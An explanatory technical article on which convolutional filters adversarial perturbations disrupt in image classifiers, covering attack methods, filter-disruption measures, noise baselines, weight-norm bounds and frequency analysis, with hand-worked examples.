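# Which convolutional filters adversarial perturbations disrupt, and where in an image classifier attacks act

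## What are convolutional filters, and what does an adversarial perturbation do to them?

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, and each convolutional layer consists of small pattern detectors called filters. Training on labelled images sets the numbers inside the filters, called weights. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to make the network give a wrong answer, though the image usually looks the same to a person. The altered image passes through several layers, often dozens, and hundreds or thousands of filters before the network gives its answer. Researchers have tried, mostly since 2019, to find out which filters the perturbation disturbs and which disturbances matter.

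Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits, using simple classifiers without convolutional layers. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, made the digits barely readable, but the classifiers still labeled about half of them correctly. Perturbations computed against a classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, made it misclassify every digit.

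### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, often three by three. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the operation: the filter slides across the grid, and at each position the computer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Laid out by position, the sums form the filter's feature map. A high value marks a place where the input matches the filter's pattern, and since the same weights serve at every position, the filter picks up its pattern wherever it occurs. (Papers also call the filter, or its output, a channel, a neuron or a unit.)

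All the filters in a layer read the same input. If that input consists of several grids, each filter has a separate slice of weights for each grid and adds the results into a single map. A three-by-three filter in the first layer has 27 weights for a colour image, and one that reads 64 feature maps from the layer below has 576. A filter of side k fits into a grid of side i at i − k + 1 positions along each axis, so maps shrink with each layer. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of five-by-five filters reduce a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200. Adding a border of zeros around the input (padding) prevents this, and moving the filter more than one pixel at a time (a stride greater than one) shrinks the map on purpose.

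Two operations usually follow the convolution. The ReLU replaces every negative number in the map with zero. Max pooling divides the map into patches and keeps the largest value in each, which makes the map smaller and less dependent on the exact position of a pattern.

Most of the older networks end with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The last of these layers produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the highest number is the network's answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It has two layers of 64 filters, max pooling, two layers of 128 filters, max pooling again, two fully connected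 layers of 256 outputs each, and a final layer with ten outputs.

### One convolution by hand

Suppose a grey image of three by three pixels has the rows (0.2, 0.8, 0.1), (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Filter V has the weights (1, −1) in both of its rows. Its weighted sum is high where the left half of the window is brighter than the right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. Filter H has (−1, −1) in its top row and (1, 1) in its bottom row, so it detects places that are brighter below than above. Each filter fits into the image at four positions. At the top right, V covers 0.8 and 0.1 in the upper row and 0.4 and 0.1 in the lower, so its sum is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.0.

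Now perturb the image: add 0.1 to every pixel in the left and middle columns and subtract 0.1 from every pixel in the right column. The same window gives 0.9 − 0.0 + 0.5 − 0.0 = 1.4. The two complete feature maps, before and after, are these:

| Window | V, clean | V, perturbed | H, clean | H, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Top right | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
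| Bottom left | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bottom right | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A toy classifier can apply the ReLU to the two maps, take the largest value of each, and use these values as the logits for "vertical edge" and "horizontal edge". On the clean image the logits are 1.0 and 1.2, so the classifier answers "horizontal edge". The perturbation raises the first logit to 1.4 and leaves the second at 1.2, which changes the answer to "vertical edge".

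Convolution is linear, so applying a filter to a perturbed image gives its result on the original image plus its result on the perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation of adversarial examples on this property in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a filter has n weights of average magnitude m, and no pixel may change by more than ε, the filter's output can shift by as much as ε × m × n. This happens when every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The maximum shift therefore grows with the number of weights, even though each pixel's change stays small. For V it is 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4, which is the shift in the right-hand windows. Under H, the effects of the same pixel changes cancel, so the output did not change. Brightening all nine pixels by 0.1, a change of the same size, would leave both maps unchanged.

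The sum rule holds for a single convolution but fails for a stack of them because a ReLU is applied between convolutions. If the perturbation had raised V's top-left value from −0.8 to −0.4, the ReLU would have returned zero in both cases, and the change would not have reached any later layer. The perturbation's effect on deeper filters therefore also depends on the image, and an attacker can change a deep filter's input only through the layers before it.

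*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) expresses the change in one filter's map as e = φ(u + r) − φ(u), where u is the layer's input, r is the disturbance of that input, and φ is the operation that produces the filter's map. In the example, e for V is 0.4 in the two right-hand windows and zero elsewhere.

### Norms, budgets and goals

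The size of a perturbation is usually measured with an ℓp norm, which Carlini and Wagner write as (Σ|vᵢ|^p)^(1/p) for a perturbation with entries vᵢ. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p goes to infinity, is the largest absolute change. The perturbation above has nine entries of plus or minus 0.1, so its ℓ1 norm is 0.9, its ℓ2 norm is 0.3 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.1. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

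An attack budget, written ε, is the largest size a perturbation may have under a stated norm. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an image z as adversarial for an original x if the classifier classifies x correctly but z incorrectly, z lies within distance ε of x, and every pixel of z stays in the valid range.

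Researchers state perturbation budgets on different scales, so the budgets have to be converted before results can be compared. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps, about 3 per cent of the range. *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* (Coppola and Lee, 2024) uses 8/255 for photographs and a much larger 0.30 for handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white. Other researchers use the raw scale, where an ℓ∞ budget of 10 means 10/255. In a well-known demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, the budget of 0.007 is on the network's own input scale and equals one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

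In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that convolutional networks with random, untrained weights have adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance on the order of the image's norm divided by √d, where d is the number of input values, and that a single gradient step finds them. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so the distance is about 1/388 of the image's norm, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with two classes and smooth activation functions, and Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it extends to the ReLU.

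Attacks also differ in their goal and in the attacker's access to the network. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output.

### The attacks

White-box attacks use the gradient of a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient with respect to the image shows whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

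The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every pixel once, by the full budget ε, in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives the targeted form, which subtracts the step and uses the loss for the class the attacker wants.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and after each one it moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points around each image and found that the runs ended at similar losses. They therefore treat PGD as about the strongest attack possible using only gradients.

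Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein, removes the need to pick a step size. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If the loss has not been rising often enough, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD search for the highest loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size. The Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier predict a target class. It minimises the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty, which is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target. It also searches for the penalty weight that gives the adversarial image closest to the original.

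*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that also minimises distance but needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it to the boundary where the label flips. There it tries small random changes to estimate the direction of the gradient, takes a step, and returns to the boundary closer to the original. Because these two attacks use only as large a perturbation as they need for each image, a filter may change less under them than under PGD simply because the perturbation is smaller.

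A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on most images it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) build the pattern up image by image. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, they add the smallest extra change that pushes that image across the decision boundary, then shrink the total back to a fixed budget. The budget is 10 under ℓ∞ or 2,000 under ℓ2, on the raw pixel scale, where an average image has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000. Their success rate, the fooling ratio, counts images whose label changes, whether or not the label was right before. Universal perturbations are convenient for measuring filters because, in the first layer before the ReLU, they shift a given feature map by the same amounts on every image. This follows from the linearity of convolution and holds except where pixels hit the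 limits of the valid range.

### The networks, and adversarial training

Most of the measurements concern a handful of designs from 2012 to 2015, several of them trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CaffeNet, a close copy of the AlexNet that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has eight layers with weights, five of them convolutional. VGG-16 has sixteen layers with weights, including thirteen convolutional layers that all use three-by-three filters. GoogLeNet has 22 and applies filters of several sizes in parallel within a layer. Papers on attacks tend to call this network GoogLeNet, while papers on what filters detect tend to call it InceptionV1. ResNets are named by depth, from ResNet-20 for small images to ResNet-152. Their shortcut connections add the input of a block of layers to its output, so a disturbance can bypass a block as well as pass through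 it.

Adversarial training replaces the images in each training step with adversarial versions computed against the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Mądry and colleagues frame this as two nested problems, in which the attacker picks the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss and the trainer picks the weights that minimise the resulting average loss. A standard network trains only on clean images.

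### Change, cause and content

The toy classifier is small enough to show that "which filters does the attack disrupt?" contains three questions. One is how much the filter's map changed between the clean and the perturbed image. V's map rose by 0.4 in two windows, and H's did not change. For real networks, researchers average such differences over many images, using several methods that do not always rank the filters in the same order.

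A filter's output can change during an attack without causing the error. V's value at the bottom right rose by 0.4, just as at the top right, but max pooling discarded it, and the answer would have flipped without it. Coppola and Lee argue, against earlier work, that measures of sensitivity show which filters change along with an attack, but that finding which of them make the network fail requires an intervention. They put chosen feature maps from the adversarial run into the clean run and record how the output changes. In the toy example, substituting V's map alone flips the answer, while substituting H's alone has no effect.

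We can tell what V detects from its four weights. A filter deep in GoogLeNet has weights that apply to other filters' maps, and a person can learn very little from reading them. Researchers instead look for the photographs that activate the filter most, or use optimisation to generate an image that does (feature visualisation). The size of a filter's change and its effect on the answer don't show what the filter detects.

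## How is the disruption of a filter measured?

To measure disruption, researchers run a clean image and its adversarial version through the same network and save every filter's feature map from both runs. They subtract one map from the other to get a grid of changes for each filter and image, often with thousands of entries. To rank the filters, they reduce each filter's grids to a single number.

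### Largest change and average change

Borkar and colleagues take the largest absolute entry in the grid. If e(i) is the change at position i of a filter's map, then

largest change = maxᵢ |e(i)| = ‖e‖∞.

Borkar and colleagues measured disruption for universal perturbations, which are the same for every image, so one value per first-layer filter is enough. When an attack is computed separately for each image, the value changes from image to image and must be averaged. Their upper bound on the measure is the sum of the filter's absolute weights times the size of the incoming perturbation, similar to the bound Goodfellow and colleagues gave for a single output.

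This measure's weakness is that it depends on one position. If a single value in a 112 × 112 map rises by 2, the map scores the same as if all 12,544 values had risen by 2. Larger maps are also more likely to contain an extreme value, which makes layers hard to compare.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, average over the whole map instead. Write F(x) for the filter's map on a clean image x, F(x′) for its map on the adversarial version, d for the number of values in the map and N for the number of images. Then

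sensitivity = (1/N) Σ (1/d) ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁,

where the sum runs over the images. For each image, one adds up the absolute changes at all positions and divides by the number of positions; the filter's score is the mean of these results. Zhang and colleagues rank the filters of each layer this way and call the highest-scoring ones (the top 10 per cent in several of their experiments) "sensitive neurons".

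Because the formula uses absolute values, a rise in one part of the map cannot cancel a fall in another, but the score does not show whether the filter's activation rose or fell. A strong change in one small region has little effect on the average over a large map. Sensitivity also depends on scale, because a filter whose values run into the tens will usually change more than a filter whose values stay below 1.

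That last problem is worst between layers, whose activations can differ greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which they call the sensitivity ratio:

relative sensitivity = (1/N) Σ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / ‖F(x)‖₁.

This is the total change divided by the clean map's total size. Liao, Liang and colleagues had already used the same ratio for a whole layer at once in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017).

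Three invented filters with maps of four values each are enough to make the measures disagree.

| Filter | Clean map | Attacked map | Largest change | Sensitivity | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 11, 11, 11, 11 | 1 | **1** | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2, 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **4** |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | **2** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A has the highest sensitivity, although its map changed by only a tenth of its size. B changed least in absolute terms but has by far the highest relative sensitivity, because it barely responded to the clean image. C has the largest change at any single position and did not change elsewhere. Which ranking is most useful depends partly on the next operation in the network. If max pooling reduces each map to one value, the outputs for A, B and C rise by 1, 0.4 and 2, and C matters most. If the network averages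 each map instead, they rise by 1, 0.4 and 0.5, and A matters most.

### Why the ratio jumps after a ReLU

Zhang and colleagues ran PGD attacks on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and computed relative sensitivity before and after each ReLU in the later layers. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, relative sensitivity rose from 1.09 after the twelfth convolution to 20.60 after the next ReLU. It rose six- to eightfold across the ReLUs that follow the tenth, eleventh and thirteenth convolutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU layers amplify the error and convolutional layers reduce it.

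The ratio of the total change to the clean map's size can rise after a ReLU, even though a ReLU cannot enlarge a change. A ReLU preserves the difference between two positive values, removes the difference between two negative values, and shrinks the difference between values of opposite sign. The ratio therefore rises only when the clean map's size shrinks by a larger factor than the change does. Suppose an attack changes a map from (−2, −2, −2, 0.1) to (−1.5, −1.5, −1.5, 0.6). Before the ReLU, the total change is 2.0 and the clean map's size is 6.1, so the ratio is 0.33. After the ReLU, the clean map is (0, 0, 0, 0.1) and the attacked map is (0, 0, 0, 0.6), so the total change falls to 0.5 but the ratio rises to 5. The next convolution produces positive and negative values again, which restores the clean map's size and lowers the ratio.

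A very high ratio is still informative. The change in a map can be no larger than the clean map's size plus the attacked map's size, so a ratio of 20.60 means that the attacked map is, on average, at least 19.6 times as large as the clean one. Filters that barely responded to the clean image respond much more strongly to the attacked one. But a single image on which the filter barely responds can outweigh hundreds of others in the average, and the ratio is undefined if the clean map is entirely zero. The measurements look unstable in this way. As the budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255, the ratio after the twelfth convolution rises steadily from 1.09 to 1.54, while the ratio after its ReLU varies between 17 and 21 with no clear trend.

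Relative sensitivities from two papers are therefore comparable only if the maps were taken both before the ReLU or both after it, and the perturbation budgets were the same. A simple rescaling will not correct for different budgets. At the thirteenth convolution, raising the budget eightfold, from 1/255 to 8/255, increased the ratio only from 1.08 to 1.88.

### Change in peak activation

Bluff, a program for exploring attacks on InceptionV1 visually, uses only the highest value in each map. Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Bluff*, treat this peak as the strength with which the filter detects its pattern anywhere in the image. They take the median peak over a set of clean images and the median over the successfully attacked images, and subtract:

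change in peak activation = median of max F(x′) − median of max F(x).

A positive result is excitation and a negative one is inhibition. Sensitivity does not distinguish between them. Treated as single images, A, B and C have values of +1, +0.4 and +2.

Das and colleagues chose medians over means because extreme values affect medians less, and because the sets of images differ in size. But a median can miss a change confined to a minority of images. Suppose a filter peaks at 2 on each of five clean images, and the attack raises the peak to 9 on two of them. The median stays at 2, so the filter appears unaffected, while the mean rises from 2 to 4.8.

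The peak also doesn't show where a filter responds. If a map goes from (3, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 3), the filter now responds in a different place. Its sensitivity is 1.5 and its relative sensitivity is 2, but its peak has not changed. For each layer, Bluff displays only the ten filters with the highest median peaks on clean images of the original class and of the target class, plus the top five on attacked images at each attack strength. A filter can therefore change a lot without being displayed if its peak stays low on both clean and attacked images.

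### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals still compare two runs but change the unit or the norm. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies classifiers of network traffic rather than images, defines a Layer Vulnerability Score as the ℓ2 norm of the change in a layer's activations divided by the ℓ2 norm of the clean activations, averaged over a batch of inputs. Liao and colleagues used the same ratio with a different norm. The ℓ2 norm squares each value, which gives concentrated changes more weight. For the three invented maps, switching to ℓ2 raises C's score from 0.5 to 1, leaves A's at 0.1 and lowers B's from 4 to about 2.8.

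Other measures are based on which units are active. *NCCR* (2025) proposes a Neuron Coverage Change Rate, which builds on neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that an input activates. It starts from a recording of every neuron's output on 1,000 images sorted by class. Images of the same class produced very similar outputs on the same neurons, so a change in which neurons are active could be a sign of an attack.

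Such counts depend on the threshold for "active". If a filter counts as active when its peak exceeds 0.5, the attack makes B active and leaves the status of A and C unchanged. With a threshold of 0.1, all three filters are active before and after the attack, so the count does not change.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also counts active units, with 0.1 as one of its thresholds, but its units are features from a sparse autoencoder rather than filters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations with a small number of active features. The paper compares original, adversarial and randomly noised images by how many features are active, how strongly they activate, and how much the sets of active features overlap.

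### Comparing an attack with random noise

Any change to an image changes its feature maps, and a filter with large weights will respond strongly to an attack, camera noise or a smudged lens. High sensitivity to an attack therefore doesn't show that the attack acts on that filter in particular. Testing this requires comparing it with the filter's sensitivity to random noise of the same size.

In the hand-worked convolution, the perturbation changed every pixel by plus or minus 0.1 and gave filter V a sensitivity of 0.2 and filter H a sensitivity of zero. If the nine signs were chosen at random instead, each window of V or H would add up four changes of 0.1 with random signs, and the absolute value of the sum would be 0.15 on average. Random noise would therefore have disturbed V three quarters as much as the chosen perturbation did. The comparison also shows that the chosen perturbation disturbed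 H much less than random noise would have, which is not clear from H's sensitivity of zero alone.

The difference between random and matched perturbations can be much larger in filters with more weights. For n weights of equal magnitude m, a perturbation of size ε with random signs typically shifts the output by about ε × m × √n. A perturbation whose signs match the weights shifts it by ε × m × n, the maximum that Goodfellow and colleagues derived. With 576 weights, the matched perturbation has 24 times the effect. No single perturbation can match every filter in a layer at every position, but if a filter's output changes many times more under attack than under equally large noise, the perturbation fits that filter's weights.

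Whether random noise is the same size as an attack depends on the norm. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε has the same ℓ∞ limit but only about 58 per cent of the ℓ2 size, so comparing the attack with this noise overstates how unusual the attack is. Randomly flipping the sign of each pixel's change in the attack avoids this problem because it preserves the size of every change and therefore every ℓp norm.

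Researchers have built the control in different ways. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) scaled uniform noise to the same magnitude as FGSM perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. The disturbance grew through most of a ResNet-110 under both kinds of perturbation, so without the noise runs, all of that growth would have seemed to come from the attack. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gave Gaussian noise the mean and standard deviation of each adversarial perturbation. It compared heatmaps of where each layer of a VGG-16 focuses and called a layer compromised if its heatmap deviated more than the median deviation under noise. About half of the noisy images exceed that median by definition, so the result shows an effect beyond that of noise only if the attack compromises a layer in clearly more than half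 of all cases.

Zhang and colleagues also plot relative sensitivity under Gaussian noise. They take the noise from a ready-made set of corrupted images with five levels of severity, but do not state that any level matches their PGD budgets. A difference between the Gaussian and PGD curves could therefore come from the kind of disturbance or from its size.

The type of noise used as a baseline also matters. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) measured the relative error of each layer under Gaussian, salt, pepper and speckle noise, and found it much higher for salt and Gaussian noise than for the other two. The error an attack causes could therefore look unusually large compared with speckle noise but not with salt noise.

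### Change is not cause

The formulas for largest change, sensitivity, relative sensitivity and change in peak activation contain no weights from later layers, so two filters with identical activation maps get identical scores even if only one of them affects the classification. A noise control can show that the attack changed a filter's activations more than chance would, but not that this change altered the classification.

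Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that a highly activated filter contributes little to a class if the weight connecting it to that class is tiny. In the last convolutional layer, they therefore pool each filter's map into one number and multiply it by that weight. They compute a confidence interval of the product for the original class and another for the class the network predicts under attack. The filter's score is the gap between the intervals, or zero if they overlap. For example, intervals of 1.0 to 1.4 and 2.0 to 2.6 give a score of 0.6. Li and colleagues found this ranking more stable than one based on the difference for a single pair of images. The multiplication works only in the last convolutional layer, because a filter in an earlier layer affects the classes through many other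 filters and has no single weight for each class.

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, use almost the same name for a different quantity. They define a neuron's sensitivity as the smallest change to its output that makes the network misclassify the image. For a neuron that feeds the logits directly, this is the correct class's lead over a rival class divided by the difference between the neuron's weights for the rival and for the correct class. If the lead is 3 and the weights differ by 0.5, the output has to rise by 6. A low value means a highly sensitive neuron, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' scale. Suri and Evans calculate the change needed for a misclassification without running an attack. Zhang and colleagues measure the change that an attack produces, so a neuron can be sensitive by one measure but not by the other.

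## Which filters within a layer are disrupted most, and why?

Borkar and colleagues found that universal perturbations change some feature maps far more than others in the same layer, especially in a network's early layers. They attribute the difference to the size of the filters' weights, which limits how far a perturbation can move a filter's output.

### How far a filter's output can move

At one position, a filter computes Σ wⱼuⱼ + b, where the uⱼ are the inputs under its window, the wⱼ are its weights and b is a constant called the bias. Because convolution is linear, a perturbation that adds rⱼ to each input changes this result, whatever the image, by

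e = Σ wⱼrⱼ.

Some terms of this sum may be positive and others negative, so they can partly cancel. The sum of their absolute values is therefore at least as large:

|e| ≤ Σ |wⱼ| |rⱼ|.

No single |rⱼ| exceeds the largest change in the input, ‖r‖∞. Putting that value in place of each |rⱼ| gives

|e| ≤ ‖r‖∞ × Σ |wⱼ| = ‖W‖₁ ‖r‖∞,

where ‖W‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of the filter, is the sum of its absolute weights. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so the limit holds for the whole map: ‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖₁ ‖r‖∞.

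Borkar and colleagues prove this by writing the convolution as a matrix. For a 3 × 3 input and a 2 × 2 filter, the input becomes a list of nine numbers and the matrix has four rows, one per window. Each row contains the filter's four weights and five zeros, so the absolute values in every row add up to ‖W‖₁. The proof also holds with padding, because a window at the border covers some zeros that the attacker cannot change, which can only reduce the sum.

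In the hand-worked convolution, filters V and H both have a norm of 4 and therefore the same limit, but only V's map reached it.

Borkar and colleagues also state the limit for perturbations measured by the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, which is never smaller than the ℓ∞ norm. For an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter limit, |e| ≤ ‖W‖₂ ‖r‖₂, where ‖W‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. To rank filters by their worst case, the ℓ1 norm of their weights is therefore better for an ℓ∞ attack, and the ℓ2 norm is better for an ℓ2 attack.

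### Several input maps, and the ReLU

A filter that reads several maps has a slice of weights for each one, and the changes from all the slices add up. If Wₖ is the slice for input map k and rₖ is the disturbance of that map, then

‖e‖∞ ≤ Σₖ ‖Wₖ‖₁ ‖rₖ‖∞.

Replacing each ‖rₖ‖∞ with the largest of them recovers the simple bound, with ‖W‖₁ now summed over all slices. In the first layer, this replacement does not loosen the bound under an ℓ∞ attack, because the same perturbation limit applies to all three colour grids.

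Deeper in the network, the simple form of the bound can hide large differences between filters. Suppose an attack changes one input map by up to 1 and another by up to 0.1. Filter P's slices for these maps have norms 2 and 1, and filter Q's have norms 1 and 2. Both filters have a total norm of 3, so the simple form limits the change in each filter's output to 3. Summing over the slices gives limits of 2.1 for P and 1.2 for Q, because Q puts most of its weight on the map that changes less. Borkar and colleagues report similar observations in other layers, but they plot the comparison only for the first.

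The limit still holds after a ReLU, which cannot enlarge a change, and after max pooling for a similar reason. But the ReLU makes the bias matter again, and a ranking by norm does not account for it. Two filters with identical weights have identical norms, but if one has a bias so low that its output is negative almost everywhere, the ReLU will turn most of its changes into zeros.

### Prediction and observation in two networks

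To test the ranking, Borkar and colleagues applied universal perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, on the 0-to-255 scale, to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. In the first layer, the predicted limit on the change in each filter's map is ten times the filter's ℓ1 norm. They ordered the filters by norm and plotted this limit next to the largest change they observed in each map. They write that the norm ranking "correlates well" with the observed maximum in both networks. They then used the ranking to choose which feature maps to repair, and masking the noise in the top-ranked half of the maps restored most of the lost accuracy.

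The agreement supports using the ℓ1 norm as a rough guide to disruption, but it does not show that the perturbation targeted filters with large weights. Random noise would probably produce a similar order, because its typical effect on a filter grows with the filter's ℓ2 norm, and filters with a large ℓ1 norm usually have a large ℓ2 norm too. Borkar and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size. Their measure, the largest change, also makes agreement more likely, because it records only the position where the perturbation happened to match the filter best.

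Coppola and Lee instead compare the weights of first-layer filters with the filters' vulnerability. They rank vulnerability by the effect of substituting the filters' attacked feature maps into the clean run, singly or in combination, and measure weights by the ℓ2 norm of each filter's kernel (its block of weights). They studied three standard networks: a four-layer network trained to distinguish handwritten threes from sevens, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, and an EfficientNetV2 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Filters with larger norms tended to rank as more vulnerable. Coppola and Lee call this correlation strong and attribute it to larger weights amplifying the adversarial noise more.

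They call the norm a potential cause and say the finding needs more datasets and models. The plot also has fewer independent observations than points. Each point is one filter's rank for one number of substituted maps, from 1 to 15, so a layer of 16 filters yields up to 240 points from only 16 kernels. Since a filter's rank hardly changes with the number of substituted maps, its points mostly repeat one another.

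The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms can rank filters differently. A filter with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 1. A filter with four weights of 0.4 has an ℓ1 norm of 1.6 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.8. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a matched perturbation changes the first filter's output by 0.1 and the second's by 0.16. A perturbation with random signs reverses the order, changing the first filter's output by 0.1 every time and the second's by a root-mean-square of 0.08.

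### Two filters with the same norm

The size of a filter's weights limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change its output, and the pattern of the weights determines how close a particular perturbation comes to that limit. For example, a 2 × 2 averaging filter has four weights of 0.25, while a 2 × 2 checkerboard filter has 0.25 on one diagonal and −0.25 on the other. Both have an ℓ1 norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so neither norm can be used to predict which filter a given perturbation will disrupt more.

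Checkerboard noise changes neighbouring pixels by +ε and −ε in turn. The averaging filter's output stays the same, because the changes in every window add up to 0.25 × (ε − ε − ε + ε) = 0. The checkerboard filter's signs either match the noise exactly or are exactly opposite, so its output changes by +ε or −ε, the largest change possible for its norm.

| Perturbation of size ε | Averaging filter | Checkerboard filter |
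|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter by ε | ε | 0 |
| Checkerboard noise | 0 | ±ε |
| Random signs (mean absolute change) | 0.375ε | 0.375ε |

Coppola and Lee also tried the standard deviation of the kernel's weights, which does distinguish these two filters. It is 0 for the averaging filter and 0.25 for the checkerboard. Usually, though, it adds little information beyond the ℓ2 norm. For n weights, the squared norm is n × (mean² + standard deviation²), so when the weights average close to zero, ranking filters by either statistic gives almost the same order. The standard deviation also doesn't capture the whole pattern of weights. A filter with 0.25 in its left column and −0.25 in its right also has a standard deviation of 0.25, but checkerboard noise leaves its output unchanged.

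Spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness alternates across an image, describes the pattern more fully. Uniform brightening has the lowest frequency, and a one-pixel checkerboard has the highest. Any perturbation is a sum of waves of different frequencies and orientations, and a convolution multiplies each wave by a factor that depends on the filter's weights and never exceeds ‖W‖₁. A filter's output changes a lot if this factor is high at the frequencies where the perturbation is strong.

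### Which frequencies carry the attack

The checkerboard example matters in practice only if real perturbations contain much fine detail. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this at the input in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They removed the high frequencies from clean images and from PGD images with a budget of 8/255, then gradually restored them. The networks were standard versions of ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10.

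With only the lowest frequencies, the networks were equally accurate on clean and attacked images. As higher frequencies were restored, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40 per cent and then fell to zero, while accuracy on the clean images kept rising. These curves are hard to interpret alone because blurring removes useful detail along with the attack, so Chen and colleagues also swapped frequencies between the clean and attacked versions of an image. When they took the low frequencies from the attacked version and the rest from the clean one, a standard ResNet-18 lost accuracy gradually as the share from the attacked version grew.

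Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work through the middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through the low and middle frequencies in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. If this holds for the networks that Borkar and colleagues studied, the output of a first-layer filter tuned to fine alternating patterns should change more than that of a smoothing filter of equal norm. This remains a prediction, because Chen and colleagues did not measure individual filters.

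A 2026 attack gives it some indirect support. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) trained a small filter, separate from the network's own filters. An attacker applies it to an image and adds the result to the original to make the network misclassify it. For a ResNet-50, the trained 3 × 3 filter for one colour channel has the rows (−0.54, 0.80, −0.53), (0.80, −1.00, 0.80) and (−0.51, 0.81, −0.53), scaled so that the largest weight has size 1. The signs form a checkerboard. The nine weights add up to only 0.10, while their absolute values add up to 6.32, so the filter responds about 63 times as strongly to a checkerboard as to a uniform area of the same amplitude. The perturbation is therefore almost entirely an amplified copy of the image's own fine detail.

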